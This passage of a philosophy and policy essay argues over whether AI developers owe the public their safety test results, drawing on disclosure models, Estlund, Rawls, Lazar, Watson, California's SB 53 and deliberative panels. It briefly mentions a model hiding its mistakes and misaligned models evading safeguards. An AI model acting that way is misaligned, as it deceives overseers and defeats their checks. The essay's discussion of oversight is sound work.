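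If concealing evidence harms a firm more than disclosing it, because staff or auditors may expose the concealment, the effect reverses. A firm that is undecided about hiding its evidence now thinks the evidence is worse than the public infers from its silence, and it expects other firms' disclosures to reveal this. Each firm's openness then encourages the others. Whether competition among AI developers helps therefore depends on whether they have more to fear from publishing a result or from being caught hiding it.

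Firms that withhold information risk being found out, but this can take years. In a case Kartik and colleagues mention, American regulators fined Honda $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Honda had a legal duty to report those claims, so a developer with no such duty would have less to fear.

Staff who speak out are more promising than the other two forces, because they can tell the public whether the firm ran the test, which the public doesn't know in Dye's model. Revealing that the test was run may be enough, even without leaking the result, since the public then knows that the firm is withholding it. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that the threshold for withholding falls as investors become more likely to learn whether the firm has information. The same happens with the safety results. Suppose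 that the public starts at 50%, and that there is an even chance of an employee revealing a hidden test just before the vote, too late for the firm to respond. The firm then hides results below 0.30, rather than below 0.41. If the chance of exposure is 90%, it hides only those below 0.09.

Those are high probabilities for a test that perhaps a dozen people know about, especially if their contracts forbid them to mention it or they don't realise that it matters to the public.

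### Known tests and unknown tests

The case for voluntary disclosure is good for tests that everyone expects a developer to run. If a developer leaves out its results on a standard test of whether models help with cyberattacks when all its rivals publish theirs, it will attract questions, and most voters could understand why. Journalists and competitors can point out the omission without inside knowledge. In such cases the public is close to the bottom row of the table, and firms would hide little unless disclosure were costly or voters were unusually trusting.

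Outsiders may not know, however, whether a developer has run a test that it devised for itself. Smith draws a similar distinction in finance. Dye's model, which assumes that investors are unsure whether a firm has information, fits earnings forecasts poorly because a firm must know something about its own earnings. It suits drug companies, whose trials produce results at times that outsiders can't predict. Similarly, the public can be sure that a frontier developer has some safety evidence without knowing whether it has checked for a particular danger. AI developers already publish some test results voluntarily, but outsiders can't tell from those results how many other tests were run.

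At a 10% probability that the test exists, the firm can hide almost every worse-than-average result, and its silence hardly lowers the public's estimate. Even this assumes that voters have thought of the test and put a probability on it. They will not notice that a result is missing if nobody outside the firm has imagined the behavior being tested. New kinds of danger are likely to appear first in tests that outsiders have not thought of, so unraveling is weakest for the dangers voters know least about.

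A developer could remove much of the doubt by announcing every test before running it. The public could then learn something from the developer's silence about a result, and the process that Grossman and Milgrom described could begin. But firms that expect bad results have the least reason to announce their tests, and the public can't blame a firm for not announcing a test that nobody else had thought of.

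## The view that firms owe the public their evidence

A firm may feel no pressure to publish a test that nobody outside it knows about, but it may still be wrong to keep the result to itself. An epistemic democrat could argue for this in four steps:

1. To decide well about a risky technology, the public needs the evidence about the risk.
2. Only the firm has some of that evidence.
3. Whoever alone holds what a legitimate procedure needs must supply it, if they can do so at reasonable cost.
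4. So the firm must supply its evidence, if it can do so at reasonable cost.

The models of voting, problem solving and discussion all support the first premise, and the second is a question of fact. The argument depends mainly on the third, which moves from what the public needs to what a particular firm owes. For example, a hospital may need a rare type of blood that only one person in the region has. Most people would hope that she gives it, but many would deny that the hospital's need obliges her to.

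The philosopher John Simmons raises the same difficulty about institutions. In his example, which the teaching notes for Pomona College's *PHILOSOPHY 33* summarise, an institution for the advancement of philosophy makes a rule, announces that it will administer it, and tells everyone to comply. The institution's good aim doesn't explain why anybody has to obey. Democracy matters far more than such an institution would, but a developer can still ask why it has to hand over its test results when the public wants them.

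Philosophers appear to have written little that answers this question for AI developers. Most work from 2025 and 2026 is about what firms should disclose and what good it would do. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that openness about the models companies use in-house would inform policy, improve safety practices and build trust. These benefits could justify a disclosure law, but a firm could agree that they are real and still deny that it owes anyone disclosure. Support for the third premise has to come mainly from more general work in political philosophy.

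### A procedure that deserves obedience

One source of support is Estlund's epistemic proceduralism, which holds that a democratic decision has authority partly because the procedure behind it tends to get things right. His model is the jury trial. If a court acquits someone, other people have a duty not to punish him privately, and if it convicts him, the jailer has a duty not to let him go, even when the verdict is mistaken. Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that verdicts create these duties partly because testimony, cross-examination and joint deliberation make trials fairly accurate. If courts chose whom to punish at random, vigilantes would have little reason to respect the results.

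A developer that hides a decisive result, like a witness who fails to testify, makes the procedure less reliable and so weakens everyone else's reason to accept its decisions. But Estlund requires only modest accuracy, so a legislature would rarely lose its authority because of a single withheld result, though it might if withholding were common.

The comparison with a witness also shows a gap in the argument. A witness usually has to testify because the court has summoned her. *On Estlund's democratic authority* describes a state's authority as its power to create duties, or to require and forbid actions through commands. Estlund's theory can therefore explain why a disclosure law would bind a firm, but it doesn't show that the firm has a duty to disclose before anyone passes the law.

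Even the explanation of why a law would bind is open to dispute. Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund relies on what he calls normative consent. If it would have been wrong for a person to refuse consent when asked, the government has authority over them as though they had consented. A developer could hardly claim it would have been right to refuse a legislature's request for safety evidence while the legislature was deciding about that risk. But *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* concludes that normative consent cannot establish political authority.

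Estlund also thinks that when something distorts public discussion and nobody can remove it, the best response may be a second departure from the ideal that offsets the first. If firms are secretive, the public could pay for its own tests, or refuse to permit a technology until the test results are published. Either might make the public's decisions more reliable, even if firms had no duty to share their evidence.

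### The duty to support just institutions

A more direct argument starts from John Rawls's claim in *A Theory of Justice* that everyone has a natural duty "to support and to further just institutions". In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, Waldron contrasts such duties with obligations that people acquire, for example by consenting or by willingly accepting the benefits of others' cooperation. A natural duty requires no such act, so a developer could have this one without having promised anything. Waldron holds that everyone has a duty not to obstruct a fair system of criminal justice, whether or not they live under it. By the same reasoning, a developer could owe something to voters in a country where it has no offices.

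In *Shall Justice Prevail?*, Specian (2022) describes an "epistemic basic structure", the institutions through which a society produces, spreads and takes in knowledge. He assigns this structure the duty, among others, to produce and spread the expert knowledge that just laws and policies require. If doing so is part of what makes institutions just, then people who have a duty to further just institutions have some duty to help spread that knowledge.

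Such a duty usually leaves people a choice about how to fulfil it, so a company could say that it already supports democracy by paying its taxes and obeying the law. The best reply, and the best defence of the third premise as it stands, is that nobody else can provide the evidence the company holds. Everyone has a general duty to help strangers, but if a child is drowning and only one swimmer is near, that swimmer has a specific duty to help the child. Likewise, being the only holder of the evidence could turn a firm's general duty into a specific one.

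This argument is only as good as Rawls's case for a natural duty of justice, however. Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, finds that case sketchy and unsatisfactory. Rawls also limited the duty where just arrangements don't yet exist, requiring people to help establish them only if the burden on themselves is small. Few countries have settled arrangements for bringing developers' evidence to voters, so this weaker requirement may be the one that applies. A firm that merely stays silent also has not clearly obstructed anything, unlike one that misleads a legislature.

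### Controlling what others can decide

A third ground rests more on the firm's position than on what the public needs. In the vote on training runs, the public would permit the runs on the evidence it has but halt them if it saw the firm's five-to-one result. The firm therefore decides the outcome by choosing whether to show the result, although the voters believe they are deciding it.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a theory of what is wrong with this. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot shape yours. Such power threatens individual freedom, equality between citizens and collective self-determination, even when it is used for good ends. He argues that when people use power to govern and the stakes are high, they must follow proper procedures and have the public's authorisation,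 and any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they do. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, and they owe this to the whole political community as well as to the people a particular decision affects.

Lazar compares authorisation with consent. Consent is of doubtful value when the person giving it doesn't know what they are agreeing to, and he thinks the same is true when a public authorises people to act in secret. A surgeon who hides how often an operation goes wrong cannot rely on the patient's signature. Similarly, a developer that asks the legislature to permit its training runs while hiding an alarming test result undermines the permission it seeks. This explains why the duty to disclose falls on that firm rather than on anyone who has useful information.

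A developer may reply that it understands the risk better than voters do and expects them to overreact. This reply rests on what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the assumption that being correct about what to do gives someone the authority to decide.

Lazar's argument doesn't fully cover this case. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions. His examples include governments that allocate welfare by algorithm and platforms that police speech, but a company doesn't govern anyone just by training a model. The duty he defends is also only to explain one's own decisions, and it doesn't extend to every technical detail. It would require a developer to say why it went ahead despite a worrying test, but perhaps not to publish a test that played no part in the decision. The comparison with consent covers more, but only where a firm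 asks for permission. Where the law lets a firm proceed without asking, a different principle has to apply.

### Creating the risk

People who endanger others normally have to warn them, whether or not a vote is coming. Lani Watson's work on epistemic rights helps to describe this as a duty that firms owe. Watson (2018), in *Systematic epistemic rights violations in the media*, defines these as rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth, and argues that many of them are claim-rights, which impose a duty on someone else. A patient who has had a diabetes test has a claim-right to know her blood-sugar level, so her doctor has a duty to tell her. A customer has a right to know whether a cake contains peanuts. Watson bases both rights on the preservation of life and health.

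Her later book, *The Right to Know* (2021), applies the idea to Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. According to Cardiff University's *With the intent to defraud or mislead*, Purdue instructed its sales representatives to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was below 1%, when it was much higher. The company disregarded a duty to give doctors and patients accurate information about its drug. Watson also counts withholding information as a way to violate epistemic rights, so a developer that says nothing about a test could violate them without telling a lie like Purdue's.

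According to Habgood-Coote's (2022) review of the book, Watson argues that people can have a right to know something even if they are unable to know it. If so, a developer could not excuse withholding its results by saying that the public lacks the training to understand them. Watson also distinguishes infringing a right, which may be justified, from violating it, which is not. A firm might therefore be justified in withholding details that would help someone build a weapon, even though doing so infringes the public's right to know.

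However, a right to information doesn't by itself show who owes it. Watson derives doctors' duty from their role in healthcare and the media's duty from its role in a democracy. AI developers have no comparable, long-established role. *Santa, socials, and secrets* (2025) contends that Watson's framework is compatible with contrasting transparency requirements for social media platforms. Something else has to connect the right to a particular firm, and a good candidate is that the firm creates the risk.

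*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a similar principle in company reporting, called impact materiality, under which companies should disclose risks to the people their activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. A company that reports only risks to itself might mention possible lawsuits but leave out the people who could get hurt. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but under a standard centred on the company, the public may learn little from these disclosures about the dangers it faces.

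Developers have a duty to warn the people at risk, who may not be the same people who vote in a national election. If a training run could cause a disaster across several countries, the developer owes a warning to people who have no vote on it. The developer owes its own staff the first warning if the run endangers only them.

### Three test cases

The four grounds give different answers when the details of the case change.

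| Ground for the duty | A bystander has the same evidence | The firm's evidence is reassuring | The evidence would change no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable procedure | Binds her too | Binds the firm | Does not bind |
| Just institutions | Binds her too, if the cost is small | Binds the firm | Hardly binds |
| Control over others' decisions | Hardly binds her | Binds the firm | Binds in part |
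| Source of the risk | Does not bind her | Hardly binds | Binds if the risk is serious |

Suppose that somebody with no connection to the AI industry receives the firm's test report by mistake. Her silence would make the vote as unreliable as the firm's silence does, and she too can support just institutions. If she can safely send the report to a newspaper, these two grounds may even give her a stronger duty than the firm has, since she would lose less by disclosing it. Most people would think badly of her if she threw the report away. But they would blame the firm much more, and only the last two grounds explain why, since she hasn't asked the public to permit anything and isn't putting anyone in danger.

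The bystander case also exposes a flaw in the third premise. Now that she has a copy, the firm no longer holds the evidence alone, so the premise, read literally, gives neither of them a duty to disclose it. Each could wait for the other to speak. The premise would be better if it covered evidence that the public has no other practical way to get.

Firms withhold reassuring evidence less often, because they generally want to publish good news. But a firm might withhold a good result to protect its methods, or because a halt would hurt its rivals more than itself. If the result would have changed the decision from halting to permitting, the firm's silence would cause a needless halt. That decision would also be mistaken, and the firm would again be controlling the outcome. A duty to warn hardly applies to good news.

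Another reason to publish reassuring evidence is that silence from safe firms protects dangerous ones. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reports that most of the world's largest companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risks, so outsiders can't tell a company that manages its risks well in private from one that doesn't manage them. Suppose that 10 of 100 firms have dangerous systems and hide the fact. If the other 90 all publish their results, the public knows that every silent firm is dangerous. If only 45 of them publish, 55 firms are silent and 18% of those are dangerous, so people have much less reason to suspect any one of them.

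Finally, some evidence would not change the vote. If the public estimate is already 20%, another alarming result won't alter the decision to halt, so making that one decision more reliable is no reason for the firm to publish it. Lazar would still want an explanation. He imagines somebody who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well, and argues that this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A community that reaches the right decision without knowing the reasons is less self-determining in a similar way. People who remain at risk may also need the information for their own choices. A patient can want to know her blood-sugar level even if it wouldn't change the treatment her doctor prescribes.

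### Two firms with weak results

The duty can't be limited to decisive evidence, meaning evidence that would change which option is best supported. If two firms held separate pieces of such evidence, each could keep its piece private as a routine result, even though the two pieces together would be decisive.

Suppose again that the public is voting on training runs, and that two developers have results from unrelated tests, each twice as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Either result alone would raise the public estimate only from 2% to about 4%, below the 5% threshold. Both together would raise it to about 7.5% (odds of 8 to 98).

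Each firm correctly calculates that its own result would not change the decision. If firms owe the public only the results they judge decisive, both may withhold theirs, and the public will permit runs that it would have halted if it had seen both results.

The harm can be large over many decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 situations are dangerous, and that each test gives an alarming result in 60% of dangerous situations and 30% of safe ones. If the firms publish everything, the public halts the runs when both results are alarming, which happens in about 7 of the 20 dangerous situations and 88 of the 980 safe ones. For people who think a disaster is 19 times as bad as a needless halt, publishing everything prevents harm equal to about 137 needless halts and causes 88 needless halts. If the firms disclose only decisive results, they disclose nothing, because neither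 result is decisive alone, and the public misses all 20 dangers.

A lower bar would not solve the problem for long, because the right bar depends on the number of firms. Combined results justify a halt once they are about 2.6 times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. Two firms reach that level together if each has results that are about 1.6 times as likely. With five firms, the figure for each is 1.2, and with ten it is 1.1. A firm that doesn't know how many others have run tests cannot work out which of its own results matter.

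The rule works better once one firm has published. Suppose a firm publishes an alarming result, five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, which raises the estimated probability of danger from 2% to about 9%. A second firm has a reassuring result, half as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Before the first firm published, this result would only have lowered the estimate from 2% to 1%. Now it would lower the estimate from 9% to just under 5%, which makes it decisive, so the second firm owes it to the public. But if two firms each have a weak alarming result, the rule requires neither to publish first, so disclosure never begins.

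The firms could compare their results privately and find that together they hold decisive evidence. They would then have to judge how much risk the public is willing to accept, which is not their decision. Sharing results would also give them more control over the vote than either had alone.

A more workable duty would require firms to publish every result from certain kinds of test, whatever it shows and however unimportant it seems. Public institutions could name the dangers to test for, such as help with biological weapons, so firms would not have to guess what voters or rivals know. Firms would then publish many results that turn out to change nothing. But nobody can pick out the important results in advance, so the argument from reliability supports the rule even though it doesn't support publishing each of those inconsequential results separately.

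The firms would also have to describe their methods. The 7.5% figure assumes the two tests are independent. If both firms used the same flawed questions, the second result might add nothing, in which case the estimate should stay at about 4%. To justify a halt, the second result must be at least about 1.3 times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe, given the first result. Outsiders can judge that only if they know how both firms ran their tests.

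Even this duty leaves firms some ways to keep the public uninformed. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to classify how AI firms might do this. Firms can influence which research is done, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust those results, or avoid acknowledging a risk. A duty to publish results mainly addresses who sees them, so a developer could comply fully and still avoid running a test because it didn't want to know the answer.

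### Whether the argument proves too much

Almost everybody holds evidence that could improve some public decision. A patient's medical records might help with health policy, and an employer's notes on why people resigned might help with a law on working hours. If the third premise is true as stated, these people owe the public their evidence too.

Reasonable cost excludes some of these cases, since losing one's medical privacy is a serious cost. It doesn't exclude them all. The employer could remove the names and publish the notes cheaply, yet few people would say that it has a duty to. A narrower premise does better:

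*Whoever exposes the public to a serious risk, or asks for permission to do so, must supply the evidence about that risk that the public cannot otherwise get, if they can do so at reasonable cost.*

This premise combines the two reasons the firm owes more than a bystander. It applies to makers of drugs, cars and chemicals, which most people would accept, but not to the patient or the employer. The size of the risk also matters. The owner of a dog that bites should warn visitors but doesn't have to publish a report. Lazar likewise thinks that standards for the use of power can be very permissive when the stakes are low.

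The narrower premise means that the original argument applies to fewer parties. A university laboratory that discovers an alarming fact about somebody else's model is not the source of the risk and isn't asking to run the model. It would therefore have only the weaker duty, shared by everyone, to support just institutions or to help people in danger. That seems acceptable for researchers, who usually want to publish, but the public might miss evidence from outsiders who have a reason to keep quiet, such as investors or suppliers.

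### If only fairness matters

Someone who values democracy purely for its fairness might reject the premise that the public needs evidence. If a vote is legitimate because everyone has an equal say, it doesn't need to be accurate, so firms can't be obliged to provide evidence on the grounds that the public needs it.

This is a good objection to the original argument, and to any defence of the duty that relies only on Estlund. It doesn't defeat the narrower premise, because the duty to warn people whom one endangers doesn't depend on a theory of voting. Lazar's argument doesn't depend on accurate decisions either. He compares the secret use of power with rule by a wise and benign dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. He cares whether citizens stand as equals and govern themselves, and a firm that secretly settles the outcome of their vote interferes with both.

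However, the two sides might want somewhat different things from the firm. An epistemic democrat wants whatever evidence would make the decision more accurate, in a form that voters or their representatives can use. Lazar wants citizens to be able to check that the powerful are acting properly. A general account of how a firm reaches its safety decisions might be enough for that, but an epistemic democrat would still ask for the test results.

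### What a firm paid to learn

A developer can also object that the evidence belongs to it. Safety tests take staff and computing power, and a rival that reads the results benefits without doing the work. Companies often keep knowledge they paid for private. Most people accept, for example, that an oil company may keep its survey of a field to itself while it bids for the land.

But if the company's tests show that one of its wells is poisoning the local water, it isn't entitled to stay silent just because it paid for the tests. Unlike knowledge about where the company can make money, these results are about what it is doing to other people. In Watson's example of the cake, the baker can keep the recipe secret but has to tell people that the cake contains peanuts.

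*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar division for research on AI. Its "disclosure ladder" separates openness about evidence from openness about capability, so that researchers can support a safety claim without revealing trade secrets. At one level, they share material only with vetted people who try to replicate the study. At another, they record that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. A developer using this approach could publish what a test found and keep its training methods private. Evidence and capability can't always be separated, since a test showing that a model can break into computer systems is evidence about both danger and capability.

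Firms have some legitimate concerns about disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* mentions that it could reveal proprietary methods to competitors, or help adversaries and misaligned models to evade safeguards. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that an organisation could face legal and reputational consequences for reporting a risk before it has a remedy, and they suggested safe-harbour arrangements to protect those who report. *Unmitigated?* adds that companies that disclose their AI risks currently gain little credit and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. Some of these concerns would ease if the law protected firms and required the same disclosure of their rivals, so a duty that would be burdensome for one firm alone could become reasonable if it applied to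 all.

If the public sees a firm's evidence and decides to halt its runs, the firm's loss may be large, but it should not count as a reason to withhold the evidence. If it did, the firm would have its best excuse for silence exactly when the evidence most clearly justified a halt. The firm had no right to permission it would have got by hiding the result, just as a baker has no right to the business of people who would have stayed away had they known about the peanuts.

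A more serious worry about payment is that firms may stop paying for tests if they have to publish the results. Suppose developers now publish a third of their safety results voluntarily. If the duty made them publish everything but also led them to run half as many tests, the public would still see 50% more results. It would see fewer only if developers cut their testing by more than two thirds. But the tests they dropped would probably be the ones they expected to go badly, which the public most needs to see. A duty to disclose may therefore need a duty to test alongside it, and Ezell and Bucknall include mandatory experimentation among their policy options.

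## The view that evidence should go to public authorities instead of the public

A developer can agree that its evidence should inform public decisions and still object to publishing it unasked. It might argue that the state should decide what firms disclose, and that firms need only obey. It might also argue that regulators, outside evaluators or a small deliberating body should receive the evidence and judge it on the public's behalf. Neither claim implies the other, though people often conflate them. A law could require firms to publish everything, and a firm could give its results to an outside evaluator without a law requiring it.

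### Why the state should require disclosure

A state's duty to seek evidence is easier to justify than a firm's duty to provide it. The state runs the decision procedure, has the power to demand evidence, and expects citizens to accept the outcome, whereas the case for a firm's duty has to explain why the public's need for evidence binds that company in particular. A legislature that votes on training runs without investigating how dangerous they are is like a court that never summons witnesses, which would have little claim to obedience.

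A law can also solve problems that no firm can solve alone, by imposing the same costs on rivals and naming the tests whose results every firm must report, so that firms with weak results no longer stay silent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, rests partly on this reasoning. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but concludes that not all developers report consistently or fully enough.

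It is harder to show that firms need only obey the law. Suppose legislators would pass a disclosure law only if they thought the probability that a technology is dangerous was above 3%. The public evidence puts it at 2%, so they don't pass one. One developer has a result that is five times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. That result would raise the probability to 9%, but no law requires the developer to reveal it, so the legislators lack the evidence that would persuade them to pass one.

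Legislators could pass disclosure laws even for unlikely dangers, since finding out about a danger is usually much less disruptive than halting the work. But they would still have to think of the danger first. A firm that knows of a danger nobody else has imagined can't reasonably wait for a law about it, and a firm that lobbied against a disclosure law is in a weak position to use its absence as an excuse. California's legislators didn't treat obeying the law as enough either. They wrote in SB 53 that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The state's duty to demand evidence therefore doesn't replace whatever duties firms have.

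### Asking for evidence that nobody outside knows about

Legislators can't ask for a particular test result if they don't know that the test took place. In Dye's model, this ignorance lets a firm with a bad result pass for one with nothing to report. A law can change that by requiring every developer either to report its result on a given test or to certify that it hasn't run the test, so that a firm can hide a bad result only by lying.

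Whether a developer lies depends on how likely the state is to find out and what the developer would lose. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. A fine for one violation would therefore be less than a day's revenue for any of them, so most of the deterrence would have to come from lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation.

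Certification works only for tests that officials can name. A law needs broader wording to cover other tests. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This includes tests that legislators did not anticipate, but the developer still decides what counts as an assessment. An engineer who notices a model hiding its mistakes while she is fixing something else may never write an assessment of what she saw.

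She could still tell an official what she saw. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or gag certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or people with responsibility inside the company. It doesn't extend this protection to employees who tell a newspaper. Such reports can reveal a hidden test quite reliably if staff are willing to make them. If a dozen people know about a test and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the state will learn of it 72% of the time. If each has only a 2% chance, it will learn of it 22% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

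Officials can also gather evidence themselves. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. An official who tests a model directly doesn't need to know which tests the developer has run. An evaluator who works inside the company can see which tests are under way and ask about any that go unreported. But if she is there only at the company's invitation, the company can limit what she sees or ask her to leave.

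### Reasons to keep some details from the public

Once the state can obtain the evidence, it has to decide who else should see it. Some evidence is dangerous to publish, such as test results that include instructions for making a weapon. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

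Voters lose little by not seeing such details if they can trust whoever does see them. In the earlier example with one very informative source, being told by an honest engineer which option the source supported was almost as useful to voters as seeing the source itself. A public authority could take the engineer's place.

This argument is stronger for dangerous details, such as a recipe for a weapon, than for trade secrets, because withholding a trade secret protects the firm rather than the public. A firm can also call an unfavorable result a trade secret, but officials who see the full text can check whether it is one.

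Citizens also depend on experts for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Christiano argues in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens should choose a society's aims, and that officials and experts should do most of the work of finding the means to achieve them. The vote on training runs fits this division fairly well, since citizens decide how much risk to accept (5% in the example) and experts estimate how large the risk is.

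But the division fails if the experts report a verdict instead of an estimate. If an agency puts the probability of disaster at 4% but announces only that the runs are "acceptably safe", it has chosen a risk threshold for everybody. Citizens who would want a halt at 3% never learn that they agree with the agency about the facts but disagree about how much risk to take.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), likewise accepts a division of labour in which people rely on experts for most of what they know. His ideal is that outsiders can recognise and accept the methods experts use to certify a finding. An agency could come close to this ideal without publishing anything dangerous by explaining how it chose its tests and what results would have led it to recommend a halt.

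### Whether a small group can deliberate as well as everyone

A panel of a few dozen people could examine evidence that would be unsafe to show to millions. If deliberation improves with the number of participants, the panel should do worse than the whole public. Berger, Singer and colleagues tested this prediction in a simulation in *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (2026).

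In the simulation, each of 169 people starts with seven reasons drawn at random from a set of 500, which vary in strength and argue for or against a proposition. The correct side is the one that the 500 reasons together support. In full deliberation, one person at a time shares a reason and everybody else takes it in. In representative deliberation, the people spend the first half of the time talking in 13 separate groups. Each group then produces one representative, who collects seven of the strongest reasons from its members, and the 13 representatives deliberate for the second half.

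When reasons varied moderately in strength and people forgot nothing, the representatives did about 4% better than full deliberation after 5 rounds, measured by the share of people on the side of the truth. After 1,000 rounds, full deliberation did about 6% better, because it had brought out many weaker reasons that the representatives never collected. When a few very strong reasons dominated the rest, full deliberation did not overtake the representatives within 1,000 rounds.

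The representatives also did better when people could remember only seven reasons and tended to forget those that contradicted their current opinion. The large group soon stopped changing its mind, but opinions began to change again when new participants with a different mix of reasons took over the discussion.

A decision that depends on one developer's test resembles the setting with a few dominant reasons, so the simulation gives some support to sending strong evidence to a small panel. But a representative in the simulation can collect only reasons that somebody already holds. When each of the 169 people holds seven random reasons, about 46 of the 500 reasons are held by nobody, and neither procedure can recover them.

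Berger and colleagues also leave out strategic behaviour and assume that representatives have no interests of their own. Their simulated people give their strongest reasons, whichever side those reasons favour, whereas a company briefing a panel would be tempted to give its most reassuring results.

A panel also needs some power over the decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes representative bodies, generally chosen by lot, that would decide questions about AI for a company or a regulator. At the lowest level of the paper's scale that involves the public, the body only advises. At higher levels, its decisions take effect unless the company or regulator vetoes them, and then become binding. Above those levels, the company or regulator commits in advance to convening a body whenever a certain condition arises.

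Private evidence is a problem for that last arrangement. If the condition is an alarming test result that only the developer can see, the developer controls whether the body meets. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a poorly informed body risks making a bad decision binding. They also want outsiders to be able to follow how the body reached its decision, which is difficult if its main evidence is secret.

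### When everyone relies on one report

Suppose that an agency sees all the developers' evidence and publishes only a recommendation to halt or permit the training runs. If voters have nothing else to go on, the recommendation is their whole body of evidence. Let r be the probability that the recommendation is right, M the probability that the majority follows it, and P the probability that the majority is right. Rearranging the formula from Dietrich and List's model, with r in place of q, gives

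P − r = (1 − M)(1 − 2r).

The right-hand side is never positive if the agency is right at least half the time, so the majority can't be more reliable than the agency.

The agency may still help a great deal. In one earlier case, the public evidence supported the right decision in only 40% of dangerous situations. An agency that was right in 90% of them would more than double a large electorate's chance of halting dangerous runs.

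The agency's accuracy depends in turn on the file that developers give it. Suppose that each evaluator has an 80% chance of reading a file as an ideal observer would, but that 10% of files would mislead even an ideal observer. One evaluator is then right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A majority of three independent evaluators is right about 82% of the time, and even an unlimited number would be right only 90% of the time. Beyond a certain point, an agency gains more from the power to demand documents that the developer left out than from hiring another evaluator.

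A trusted agency can make an electorate less reliable if voters have good evidence of their own. Suppose each voter's experience leads them to the right answer 60% of the time, independently of everyone else's. A very large electorate would then almost always be right without any agency. But if more than a sixth of voters follow the agency instead, a wrong recommendation produces a wrong majority, and the electorate becomes only as reliable as the agency. The risk is greatest for questions about tools that millions of people already use, and much smaller for questions about unreleased models.

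### What makes an agency credible

Voters may doubt that the agency is honest. Suppose an honest agency would sound an alarm in 80% of dangerous situations and 10% of safe ones. An alarm from it is eight times as likely if the danger is real, so the alarm raises a 2% probability of danger to about 14%.

Suppose voters think there is an even chance that the agency serves the industry and reports that the runs are safe whatever it finds. Its alarms are as convincing as before, because only an honest agency would raise one, but its reassurances are much less convincing. If the public's estimate is 8%, reassurance from an agency known to be honest lowers it to about 2%. The same reassurance from the suspect agency lowers it only to 5.2%, which is still above the public's threshold for a halt.

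People may instead suspect that officials exaggerate dangers to gain power, which makes alarms less convincing. If voters think there is a 30% chance that the agency sounds an alarm whatever it finds, an alarm raises their estimate of the risk from 2% to only 4.5%. That is too low to justify a halt, even if this particular alarm is honest.

An agency's good track record is limited evidence that its safety reports can be trusted, because dangerous situations can be rare. If 20 of 1,000 situations are dangerous, an agency that reports all of them as safe without examining any is right 98% of the time. Voters would learn more from tests of the agency on cases with known answers, such as AI models that independent researchers have deliberately made dangerous.

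The agency could also let people with opposed interests examine the secret file together. If a critic of the industry and an engineer from the company agree on what a test found, neither could have slanted the account without the other's consent. The agency could state in advance what result would count as alarming, so that officials can't change the standard after seeing the file.

### Existential risk and political equality

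Letting a few trusted people judge the evidence for everyone raises the question of whether they should also make the decision. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024) that existential risk weakens the case for giving everyone an equal vote, though they don't go as far as saying that a trusted few should decide.

Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or which generation they belonged to. Rawls thought such people would insist on equal political liberty. Porter and Gibbons reply that they would also care greatly about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's prospects permanently. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six.

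Porter and Gibbons argue that democracies seem poorly suited to reducing such risks, because voters know little about politics and reason badly about it, while politicians who want re-election favour quick benefits. Since nobody knows which system would do best, people choosing principles have a reason not to rule out every non-democratic system in advance. Porter and Gibbons would allow experiments with systems that respect all the other basic liberties, such as ones that give more power to the well informed. They don't claim that this reason outweighs everything that favours political equality.

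They answer the reply that epistemic democrats would make by arguing that real voters probably lack the competence that both Condorcet's theorem and the argument from diversity require. They add that the best option is often missing from the ballot.

Private evidence strengthens Porter and Gibbons's argument less than it might seem to, because they are mainly concerned with voters who fail to learn or use available information. A developer that keeps a test result to itself will mislead a council of experts too. If the state can give such a council access to the result, it can do the same for an elected legislature, or an agency that answers to one, without taking away anybody's vote.

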